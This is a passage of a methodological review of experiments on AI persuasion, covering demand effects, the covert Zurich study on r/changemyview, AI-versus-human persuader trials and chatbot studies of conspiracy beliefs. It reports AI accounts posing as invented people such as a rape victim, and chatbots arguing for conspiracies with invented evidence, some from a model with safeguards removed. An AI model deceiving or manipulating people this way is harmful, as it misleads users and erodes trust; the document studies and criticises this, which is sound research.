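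Researchers have a duty to correct any false beliefs their experiment leaves people with, and a short explanation may not be enough. In a 1975 study by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received made-up scores. After learning that the scores were fictitious, students who had received high scores still thought they were better at the task. Explaining to students how such impressions persist worked better.

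Correcting what participants were told is harder with a chatbot than with a printed essay, because the chatbot may tell each person something different and researchers have to check each transcript to find out what needs correcting. In the later writing-assistant experiments, telling participants about the bias afterwards did not undo the change in their attitudes. A compulsory quiz like the one Akbulut and colleagues used can show that people understood the debriefing, but not that their views have returned to where they were. Asking for the attitude rating again after the debriefing would test that.

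### The Reddit experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post arguments there without telling anyone. The team's anonymous draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), criticises earlier studies for relying on paid participants who know that researchers are observing them.

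The team randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. For generic replies, the language models received only the post. For personalised replies, they also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies, a language model chose the best through a knockout tournament, and an account posing as an ordinary user posted it, typically about 15 minutes later. The researchers said they checked every comment for harmful content.

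| Type of reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI reply | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI reply | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on winning comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The personalised and generic replies did about equally well, so profiling people made no detectable difference. All the AI replies did much better than the human comments, but this comparison is less reliable because the random assignment was only between types of AI reply. The human figure also includes everyone who chose to comment, however hastily, while each AI reply was selected from 16 candidates.

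The team also discarded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of the original 1,061. If people who found the AI unconvincing deleted their posts more often, this would have inflated the AI's success rate, just as dropping suspicious participants can. If the deletions were spread evenly and none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the personalised rate would be 0.18 × 478 ÷ 1,061, or about 8%, which is still above the human figure. Deletions alone are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* also criticises the team for not controlling for bots, trolls and the forum's reward system.

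Posters didn't know the researchers were there, so they weren't awarding deltas to please them. But r/changemyview has demand characteristics of its own. People who post there have announced that they are open to changing their minds, and a delta is a public courtesy as well as a report of a changed view. Nor does a delta require a complete reversal. In an example the researchers reproduce, a poster awards one to a commenter for pointing out factors the poster had ignored. The results therefore can't be converted into points on an attitude scale, and comparing them with a survey experiment wouldn't show how large the survey's demand effect was.

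The AI accounts also gained credibility by lying about who they were. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), a post by the forum's moderators, lists some of the invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. This makes it impossible to tell how much of the AI's success came from its arguments and how much from fabricated personal experience.

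The researchers submitted the project to a University of Zurich ethics committee in April 2024. The committee considered the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. The team went ahead even though the forum banned undisclosed AI content. The moderators say the team also switched from the values-based arguments in its original plan to personalised ones without consulting the committee. In its instructions to the profiling model, the team falsely claimed that users "have provided informed consent".

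In March 2025, the team told the moderators what it had done. It apologised for breaking the rules but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking them. The moderators complained to the university. They reported that the ethics commission had given the principal investigator a formal warning, but had described the risks as minimal and the findings as too important to suppress. In late April, the moderators told the forum's users about the experiment.

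In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she has seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to humans on the forum. Losing that trust would also harm people who never received an AI reply. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, though that method can't show whether the people who wrote the posts would have changed their minds.

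The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who ask first, and that they objected to a team manipulating members instead of just observing them. Researchers can hide a chatbot's aim without hiding that they are running a study, as in the trial reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

It remains unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that nobody at the university was working on it while it ran. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but did not yet know whether to investigate the university or the individuals. The university's ethics committee said it would review such projects more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

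The researchers then offered the forum a "full and deeply felt apology", according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. They decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, so they can't determine whether the deleted posts distorted the result.

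## Designs that limit demand without deceiving participants

The Reddit team hid its experiment because people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. Researchers who disclose their study can instead try to limit this effect by comparing the persuasive chatbot with a more informative control than a chat about dogs, changing when they ask their questions, or penalizing insincere answers.

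### Comparing one persuader with another

In the invented nine-point study, the placebo conversation didn't remove the three points of reporting shift that came from hearing one side argued. A less puzzling placebo wouldn't remove them either. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had the placebo group talk about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. Those topics make the study more believable than a conversation about dogs would, but they still give participants no reason to raise their support for a petition about nuclear weapons.

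Removing those three points requires a comparison group that hears the same side argued. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Participants talked to an AI or a human persuader without being told which. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific users to world championship debaters, some of them competing for £1,000 bonuses. A third group had a placebo conversation with an AI.

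In the first two experiments, which concerned policy opinions, the AI moved attitudes by 13.9 points relative to the placebo. The best human group, debaters who had practised with a coaching tool, managed 9.7. In the third, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm managed 6.9 points and the AI 5.9 more than that. If both kinds of conversation cause the same reporting shift, it cancels out:

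AI effect − human effect = (real change from AI + shift) − (real change from human + shift)

The result shows how much more persuasive the AI is than a person, but not how far either changes minds. If three points of each effect were reporting shift, the AI's effect would fall from 12.8 points to 9.8, and the canvassers' from 6.9 to 3.9. The gap would still be 5.9 points, but the AI would be 2.5 times as persuasive as the canvassers instead of 1.9 times.

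The method fails if one persuader gives participants a stronger cue than the other. The AI wrote 294 words per message, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The extra claims seem more likely to have worked as evidence than as a cue, since a dozen claims for one side already make the persuader's aim plain. But a longer case might also make participants feel they were expected to change their minds more.

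A written message can also serve as the comparison. In the earlier British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single message by the same model, a difference of 2.9 points. The model argued for the same side in both, so a demand effect that depends only on participants knowing that side can't explain the difference, though one that grows with the length of the exchange could.

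### Anthropic's test with indisputable facts

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was an early attempt to measure response bias directly. Anthropic recruited 3,832 people, who rated their support for a claim, such as that emotional AI companions should be regulated, from 1 to 7. They then read an argument of about 250 words for the claim, written by a person or a model, and rated their support again.

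In the control condition, participants read arguments by an older model, Claude 2, against undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water. These arguments wouldn't convince a sensible person, so any change in participants' answers should come from carelessness, chance or a wish to go along with the argument. The average change was close to zero.

This is good evidence that participants didn't agree with whatever they read, but much weaker evidence about opinions, because moving from 4 to 5 on AI companions looks more reasonable than denying that water freezes at 0°C. Participants may also have taken the absurd argument for an attention check and stood firm to be helpful. On the real topics, most participants didn't move or moved up by one point, which is about what a polite person might do. Anthropic acknowledged that some may have reported larger shifts to appear persuadable or to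 follow the instructions properly.

A closer control would use a question on which people can reasonably disagree and an argument that takes a side without giving reasons. If ratings still moved, the shift would estimate the demand effect plus whatever weight people give to a bare assertion.

### Having the chatbot argue both sides

Researchers can randomly assign the chatbot to argue for a policy with some participants and against it with others. Suppose that, relative to a placebo, support rises by 9 points in the first group and falls by 5 in the second:

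movement that follows the chatbot = (9 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7 points

push in one direction = (9 − 5) ÷ 2 = 2 points

The two points might come from social desirability, if supporting the policy sounds kinder than opposing it, or from the policy's supporters having better arguments. The design can't tell these explanations apart, but it keeps both effects out of the seven points.

Having the chatbot argue for each side doesn't remove ordinary demand effects, because a participant who wants to please the researchers can follow the chatbot in either direction. This limits what the ballot-measure experiment by Lin and colleagues can show. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points when the chatbot argued for the measure, and support among its proponents fell considerably when the chatbot argued against it. Participants who wanted to be helpful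 could have produced both shifts, even though a wish to sound tolerant can't explain both.

Having the chatbot argue opposite sides in different arms has a second use that researchers seem to neglect. They can truthfully tell participants that chance decided which side the chatbot took and that no answer about the policy is preferred. This is meant to keep participants from assuming that the researchers share the chatbot's aim. It won't help with participants who think the researchers simply hope to show that AI is persuasive. Like an explicit demand cue, the announcement should come after the conversation.

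### Leaving out the first attitude question

Orne thought that giving people the same test twice leads them to think a change is expected. If researchers measure attitudes only after the conversation, participants have no earlier answers to move away from or stay consistent with. Random assignment still makes the groups comparable, so the difference between their final answers is a valid estimate of the treatment effect.

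The drawback is precision. A first answer predicts much of the second, and adjusting for it removes a lot of random variation. If *r* is the correlation between the two answers, then roughly:

sample needed with a first question = sample needed without one × (1 − *r*²)

If participants answer the same question before and after treatment, and their answers correlate at *r* = 0.8, a study that would otherwise need 1,000 people needs only 360. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared designs that ask once with designs that ask twice in six experiments and found no significant difference in the treatment effects. They recommended asking twice whenever possible, and many researchers who do so now cite their paper.

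Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran a much larger test. They ran six political science experiments in three samples totalling 13,163 American adults, and randomly varied whether participants answered the outcome question before the treatment as well as after it. One experiment told people that foreign aid takes up only about 1% of the federal budget. Another described a policy as "welfare" or as "assistance to the poor". Effects were slightly but consistently smaller when people had answered beforehand. The researchers still favour asking twice in most studies, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the small bias.

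If the first question mainly helped participants confirm the hypothesis, as researchers usually worry, asking it would make effects larger. The effects shrink instead, which looks more like participants sticking to what they had already said. Taken at face value, this suggests that AI persuasion experiments slightly underestimate the true effect when they ask twice.

I would be wary of taking it at face value, a cautious reader might reply, because none of these experiments involved a conversation.

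The treatments in the 2021 experiments were a sentence of information or a change of wording, so participants could easily miss what the researchers were comparing. In one experiment, with 965 students, many people whose answers had changed said their opinion had not. Someone who has just spent nine minutes reading about net zero is more likely to notice that a question is repeated. An AI persuasion team could test whether asking the question beforehand affects the results by asking it of only a random half of its sample.

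Some survey researchers go further and put every participant through both conditions, with a rating after each. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show what this design estimates when the first condition affects the second rating:

estimate = true effect + (carryover from control − carryover from treatment) ÷ 2

In a crossover design, each participant has both a persuasive chat and a placebo chat, so effects of the first can carry over into the second. Suppose a chatbot raises support by 9 points, and 8 of those points remain when the same person then has the placebo chat. If the placebo has no carryover, the estimated effect is 9 + (0 − 8) ÷ 2 = 5 points. Liu and Zhang endorse the design when the two carryovers are plausibly equal, but warn that the standard test often fails to detect a difference between them. Such a difference is almost guaranteed in persuasion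 on a single issue. Participants also see both conditions, which makes the hypothesis easier to guess.

### Paying for correct answers

A participant who loses money by agreeing with a misleading chatbot has a reason not to agree just to be polite. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) built an experiment around this incentive in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They recruited 1,242 Americans on Prolific, and 888 of them took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. On about half of the questions, chosen at random, the persuader was assigned to steer them to the wrong answer. For instance, Claude told one person that Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour*, when the right answer was the *Beagle*.

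| | Correct answers | Difference from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% | |
| Claude, arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Human, arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude, arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Human, arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, found a drop of 17.5 points when it argued for the wrong answer.

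Following bad advice could cost participants a little money. Only the 50 most accurate of the 708 people with a persuader won a £10 bonus, so an average contestant's chance of winning was worth about 71p. One wrong answer cost a fraction of that, and it cost nothing for anyone already out of the running. Economic games run by de Quidt and colleagues showed that stakes this low don't reliably stop people from obliging researchers.

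The instructions probably did more than the money to limit demand. The researchers told quiz takers that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful" and rewarded them for being right, so the obvious way to be a good participant was to answer correctly rather than agree with Claude. The quiz takers' later behaviour also looks more like judgement than obedience. When Claude argued for wrong answers, the rate at which people followed it fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question. People who had stayed confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% before.

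Payment doesn't remove the effect of trust in the setting. The researchers banned web searches, so someone who had never heard of Darwin's ship had little to rely on except the persuader. Outside the experiment, they could look it up. The quiz takers also had no prior attachment to most of the answers, which makes them easier to persuade than people with a settled view on immigration.

The larger limitation of paying for accuracy is that opinions have no correct answers, so researchers can't pay people for being right about whether net zero is worth the cost. They can pay for correct beliefs about the facts a chatbot cites, such as what a policy would cost or how many people it would affect. If those beliefs change when people are paid for accuracy, and the opinion changes with them, the opinion change is more credible, although people can accept a fact and still not think it matters.

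### Asking again later

A participant who wanted to be agreeable during an experiment may no longer want to be a few months later. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited people from their experiments with human experts to a follow-up survey. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people rated their issues again, between 5 and 10 months after the conversation. Among the conversations they re-rated, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

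The team argues that effects lasting for months are hard to reconcile with people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. In the experiments on conspiracy beliefs, where effects lasted two months, this argument applies only to the part of the effect that lasted. The other 11 points disappeared, and the follow-up can't show how much of that was real change that people forgot and how much was concession they had no reason to repeat. About 15% of the real change lasted if all 12.9 points were real, and about 32% if only 6 were.

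Even the part of the effect that lasted until the follow-up may not be a change of mind. Someone who raised their rating to be agreeable may remember having come round to the policy, even if they forgot the exact rating, and answer the same way to avoid seeming fickle. They may also take their earlier answer as evidence of what they think, in which case a change in what they reported has become a real change of mind. The follow-up came from the same team and used the same three questions, so it could easily have reminded people of the original study. Ten months is a long time to remember a survey, but one in ten participants repeating a 19-point concession would be enough to produce the average of 1.9 points.

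The comparison with human persuaders is more informative, because people in both groups had heard one side argued and had an earlier answer to repeat. The AI group was still 1.5 points ahead at the follow-up. This lead isn't conclusive either, because the AI group had moved further at first and so had a larger shift to repeat. If everyone repeated 15% of their original shift, the AI group would be about 0.8 points ahead without any lasting persuasion.

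Researchers can test whether participants at follow-up are just repeating the rating they gave right after the conversation by skipping that earlier rating for a random half of them. This half has no post-conversation answer to remember, so if the later effect is just as large among them, repetition isn't the cause.

Another option is to place the question in a later survey on many subjects, with no mention of the chatbot. Participants can agree at the start to receive further surveys, so nobody has to lie to them. If participants don't connect the two surveys, this design removes politeness towards the chatbot and most of the study's immediate cues. It can fail if the people who return differ between groups. A null result is also ambiguous, since the original effect may never have been real or may have worn off.

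### Asking for signatures and money

Measuring actions seems to avoid demand effects, because signing a petition or giving up money is harder to do insincerely than moving a slider. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 14,779 British adults either talked to an AI about one of several real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty, or had a placebo conversation. The table gives the difference between the two groups.

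| Action | Effect of the persuasive conversation | What it cost the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition, first experiment | +12.8 percentage points | Name, email address and agreeing to receive emails |
| Signing the petition, second experiment | +19.7 percentage points | The same |
| Giving part of a study bonus to the organisation behind the petition | +4.9% of the bonus, or 8p | Money |
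| Clicking up to 100 times to raise 3p per click for it | +2.3 clicks | Effort |
| Leaving the money raised with it instead of switching to another charity | +11.3 percentage points | Nothing |

The increase in clicks depended partly on one petition, about child poverty, and was no longer statistically significant without it. The effects were generally large where the action was free or required only a signature, and small where it took money or effort. Both demand and sincere but limited enthusiasm for a cause would produce that pattern.

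The conversations changed attitudes less than they changed signing rates. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 SD and support for the organisation by 0.18 SD. The increase of 19.7 percentage points in signing was at least 0.39 SD, more than twice either effect on attitudes, because the SD of a yes/no outcome can't exceed 50 points.

If participants were only being polite, one might expect the reverse, since changing a rating is easier than handing over an email address. But the chatbot was instructed to get people to sign, and the study then offered them the chance. A direct request for a particular action resembles the favours that the economists asked of their participants. So the signature may be more exposed to demand than the attitude rating, even though signing takes more effort.

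Most of the effect on behaviour came from people who already supported the petition, while the effect on attitudes came mainly from those who didn't. This fits ordinary campaigning, where a sympathetic person often needs only to be asked. The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won most signatures. If some versions had made people more eager to please, both outcomes should have risen together. This is modest evidence that demand didn't cause the differences between versions, but a demand effect common to all of them would not show up in this comparison.

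In the last of the expert experiments, which tested donations, Hackenburg and colleagues had participants talk to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a placebo conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3p per person (95% confidence interval 16.6p to 26.0p) and the canvassers by 6.6p (1.5p to 11.6p). The AI's effect was about three times that of the canvassers, whereas on policy attitudes it had been a little under twice as large.

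Participants who gave away real money may still have been responding to demand. They could give at most £1, which came from the study, and people may part more easily with a bonus they have just received than with money from their own account. Participants also made the choice inside the study, where researchers would see it and where keeping the whole pound might look mean.

These features can't create the 21.3p by themselves, because the placebo group had the same pound and the same observers. They do make it easier to act on any pressure that the persuasive conversation adds. The comparison with the canvassers is a stricter test, because they asked for the same money for the same charity in the same study, and the AI still raised 14.7p more. A general wish to look generous in front of researchers can't explain that gap unless the AI strengthened that wish more than the canvassers did.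 Participants did rate the AI higher than the canvassers for drawing them into commitments and concrete plans to give. If that pressure led them to give, the AI did influence them, and it might work outside a study too, but it needn't have changed what they thought of the charity.

About four and a half months later, participants received a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what participants gave this time. A lasting change of attitude towards Save the Children would probably have affected these later donations, so the original donations look more like a temporary response. Participants may originally have felt sincere sympathy, pressure from the persuader, or a sense that a good participant would give.

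A more demanding test would have participants decide privately whether to donate their own money. Each group could receive a different donation link to use or ignore after the study, and the charity could report only the total raised through each link. The researchers could then truthfully promise never to learn who donated. Few people would donate, so the study would need a very large sample, but those who did would have little reason to do so to please the researchers.

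## The studies of AI and conspiracy beliefs

Experiments in which a chatbot argues with people who believe conspiracy theories are a good test of demand and trust. One group of researchers has run much the same procedure many times, sometimes varying what participants hear about the chatbot or what it argues. The quality of the arguments should make little difference if participants lower their ratings just to be agreeable, as should the way researchers introduce the chatbot if the arguments change participants' minds.

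### The original experiments

The series began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which involved 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory in their own words and gave their evidence for it. A language model condensed each response into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers told participants that they would talk to an advanced AI, but did not tell them that it had been instructed to argue them out of the theory.

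Participants then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The control group talked to the same AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether they preferred dogs or cats. Everyone then rated the sentence again.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The widely quoted figure of about 20% comes from these results. The researchers surveyed people from the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant change from their ratings straight after the chat. About 32% had dropped out by two months, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the average effect would still be about 11 points (16.8 × 0.68). Short-lived politeness is therefore an unlikely explanation, though misplaced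 trust could still explain the drop in belief.

Demand effects could also have arisen before the chat began. The first experiment asked, "What is a significant conspiracy theory that you find credible and compelling?", which assumes that the participant has one. Someone with no strong views might name the faked moon landing anyway, rate their belief in it at 65 out of 100, and drop it as soon as the chatbot objects. The control group doesn't correct for this, because its participants chatted about unrelated topics such as firefighters and the chatbot never challenged their theories.

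The researchers noticed that more people endorsed a conspiracy theory (72%) than earlier surveys would suggest. They suspected that a list of 15 theories, which participants had just rated, had suggested ideas to them. In the second experiment they dropped the list and asked more neutrally whether people found any such theories compelling. Endorsement fell to 65%, and the effect was also smaller. Half-hearted believers may therefore have inflated the first result. People who called their theory extremely important to their worldview are the least likely to have named one just to be helpful. Among them, the effect across both experiments was 5.8 points, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero.

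Participants also lowered their ratings of other conspiracy theories they already believed, by 9.4 points after the debunking chat and 3.3 after the control chat. Costello and colleagues take this as a sign that participants had absorbed the arguments. But evidence about the moon landing has little bearing on who shot Kennedy, and participants who had decided that the researchers wanted fewer conspiracy beliefs would lower every rating.

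Some participants named conspiracies that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. Their belief didn't fall significantly, and the change in their belief differed significantly from that of people who named false theories. If the procedure alone had made people lower their ratings, these participants should have lowered theirs too. However, they made up only 1.2% of cases, and the chatbot may have conceded that they were right, in which case their ratings were also consistent with following the chatbot.

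### The expression of concern

All of these figures are provisional. In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while a journal investigates. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the published analysis did not apply the screening rules as the paper described, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* doesn't appear to have ruled on it since.

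The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). These replications make it unlikely that a data error produced the whole effect. They aren't evidence against demand effects, because participants who see the same cues would probably respond to them in the same way.

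Soon after publication, a commenter on PubPeer, a website for discussing published research, had also complained that the paper gave little information for judging the credibility of its claims. The complaint was about reporting rather than demand characteristics. Other users pointed out that the paper answered many of the commenter's questions, and a spokeswoman for *Science* said the comment was unrelated to the expression of concern.

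### Changing one feature at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why the conversations worked by randomly assigning 1,290 American conspiracy believers to the usual procedure or one of seven variations. The experiment used GPT-4.

| Version | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Usual procedure | 10.9 |
| Participants read beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
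| Researchers present the chat as a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI has instructions to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants rate the theory before giving their evidence for it | 10.3 |
| The sentence they rate leaves out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| AI has instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the usual procedure. The chatbot still told people that their theory was false, but then used stories, analogies and appeals to emotion, such as asking them to think about the victims of 9/11. This is close to a control in which the AI takes a side but gives no evidence, which Anthropic's test with indisputable facts lacked.

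Participants in this group could tell which answer the chatbot wanted, so their shift gives a rough ceiling for any demand effect that depends only on knowing that. In a later experiment by the same team, belief fell by 1.4 points after a control chat. Subtracting this drift from both figures gives:

(3.8 − 1.4) ÷ (10.9 − 1.4) = 2.4 ÷ 9.5 = about 25%

On this estimate, demand could explain up to a quarter of the usual effect, or about half if the true fall in belief without facts was at the top of its confidence interval. This upper limit is too low if agreeable participants need an excuse to change their answer. Lowering a belief rating from 80 to 70 looks reasonable after several paragraphs about how hot the steel in the twin towers became, but odd after an appeal to consider the victims' families.

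The debate version is a useful check on demand effects, because people in a debate have a reason to defend their side. If participants were mainly trying to do what the study asked of them, their beliefs should have changed less than usual. They changed about as much as usual, but the estimate is imprecise enough that the debate could have reduced the effect by up to 3.6 points.

Telling people about the chatbot's aim also made no detectable difference. This result is still compatible with *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, in which warnings cut attitude change by 48%. A 48% cut would be about 5.2 points here, and the margin of error allows a loss of up to 6.1 points. The researchers calculated at least a 97% probability that half or more of the effect remained after the disclosure, so the chatbot's apparent neutrality probably didn't cause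 most of it.

In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. Talking to a chatbot that fact-checked the claims reduced belief more than either a control chat or a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. The statement made the approved answer plain, so knowing that answer can't by itself explain the conversation's advantage. But this is a weaker test than the conversation without facts, because people can skim past a single statement more easily than a chat they have to take part in.

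Politeness towards the chatbot doesn't explain much either. In a second experiment for *Just the Facts*, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation and by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the participant's theory. Compared with the control chat, the message had about 79% of the conversation's effect (95% credible interval 58% to 101%), even though participants had no exchange in which to be polite. In the first experiment, the chatbot instructed to inform rather than persuade did far less to build rapport and was just as effective.

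The researchers also asked participants to explain their ratings. Those who had lowered them mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise. But the researchers asked anyone whose rating had fallen what they had found persuasive, which presumes that they were persuaded. A sceptic might object that this wording made it awkward for participants to say they had lowered their ratings because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

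Theories about very recent events could provide another test, since there is less evidence to argue with. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can counter such theories while they are still emerging. If evidence drives the effect, the effect should usually be smaller for a week-old theory than for one about the moon landing, provided that people hold both equally firmly. There is no reason to expect this difference if the effect comes from demand.

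### Believing the facts because of who supplied them

Removing the facts shows that they matter, but not why people accept them. A participant may believe the chatbot's account of the moon landing because it is coherent, or because they trust the researchers who supplied the chatbot. In the conversation without facts, the chatbot gave participants almost no evidence to take on trust. The small effect in that version therefore rules out simple deference to the chatbot's verdict as the main explanation, but participants in the original version may still have accepted the evidence because they trusted its source.

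In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested one kind of trust by telling some of their 955 participants that the chatbot was an AI and others that it was a human expert. PsyPost reported that the conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs about equally in both groups. If participants believed what they were told, the belief that machines are unusually objective doesn't fully explain the effect. But an expert has authority too, and researchers had chosen the source in both cases. Researchers could better test trust in the experimenters by attributing the same messages to somebody with no credentials, such as an anonymous social media account.

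*Just the Facts* pools three experiments with 2,594 people and finds that people who trust AI more change their beliefs more, by 2.1 points for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale. Trust is not essential, since the effect was still 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average. However, the trust question was about "new AI technologies like ChatGPT", and a person can distrust those while trusting the researchers.

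The closest proxy for trust in the experimenters is trust in institutions, which the second of the original experiments measured. People with more institutional trust showed larger effects. But the researchers asked about it after the conversation, and people who had just given up a theory about government lies might well have reported more trust in institutions as a result.

Social desirability also complicates these experiments when people are ashamed to hold the theory. In an experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, a chatbot reduced belief compared with two control conditions, and improved attitudes towards Jews among people who had started with unfavourable ones. The participants had already admitted the belief to researchers, so they were willing to look bad. But repeating the belief is more embarrassing after a chatbot has spent several minutes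 explaining why it is false and antisemitic, and participants in a control chat on another subject would not feel that change. Researchers can separate the effect of this embarrassment from the effect of the arguments only if they also test a chatbot that argues for conspiracies.

### When the chatbot promotes the conspiracy

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments of this kind with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. Participants were then randomly assigned to a chatbot that argued the theory was true or one that argued it was false. Except where noted in the table, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

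| Model | Change when promoting | Change when debunking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first row, beliefs moved in the direction the chatbot argued by an average of (13.6 + 12.1) ÷ 2, or about 12.9 points. The shift that was the same whichever side the chatbot argued was (13.6 − 12.1) ÷ 2, or about 0.8 points towards the conspiracy. There was no control chat, but any drift shared by both groups cancels out of the 12.9. A general pull towards the respectable answer would have made debunking much more effective than promotion, and on average it wasn't.

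These results are strong evidence against the idea that participants were trying to please researchers who care about the truth. Few people would think a university wants them to believe that the government sprays chemicals from aeroplanes to control behaviour, yet participants' ratings rose when a chatbot said so. However, as in any experiment where the AI argues both sides, participants who thought the researchers hoped to show that AI is persuasive could still have changed their ratings to give them that result.

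The experiment with the accuracy rule counts against that possibility too, at least as a full explanation. Under that rule, GPT-4o sometimes refused to promote the theory or ended up arguing against it. But even when it did argue for the conspiracy, its effect was only 64% as large as without the rule. Participants who only wanted to follow the chatbot could tell which way to move just as well in either case. About a third of the effect therefore seems to have depended on what the chatbot was free to claim, unless the rule also made it sound less confident.

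Deference to the AI is harder to dismiss. In the researchers' automated fact-check, 88.6% of the claims Gemini 3 Pro made when promoting conspiracies were false, as were 82.1% of Grok 4's. Both models raised belief in the conspiracies by at least 16 points. In the first experiment, participants rated the promoting and debunking chatbots about equally unbiased. In all four experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the chatbot argued, while frequent users of AI moved less. Participants evidently accepted much evidence that they could not check during the chat.

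They did so even though the consent form said that information in the study might not be accurate, which makes blind faith in the researchers a less likely explanation. But the general warning about AI bias that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested had no detectable effect, and participants may pay even less attention to a line in a consent form. People could also have trusted the chatbot because they trust chatbots at home, and that trust would also be present outside the experiment.

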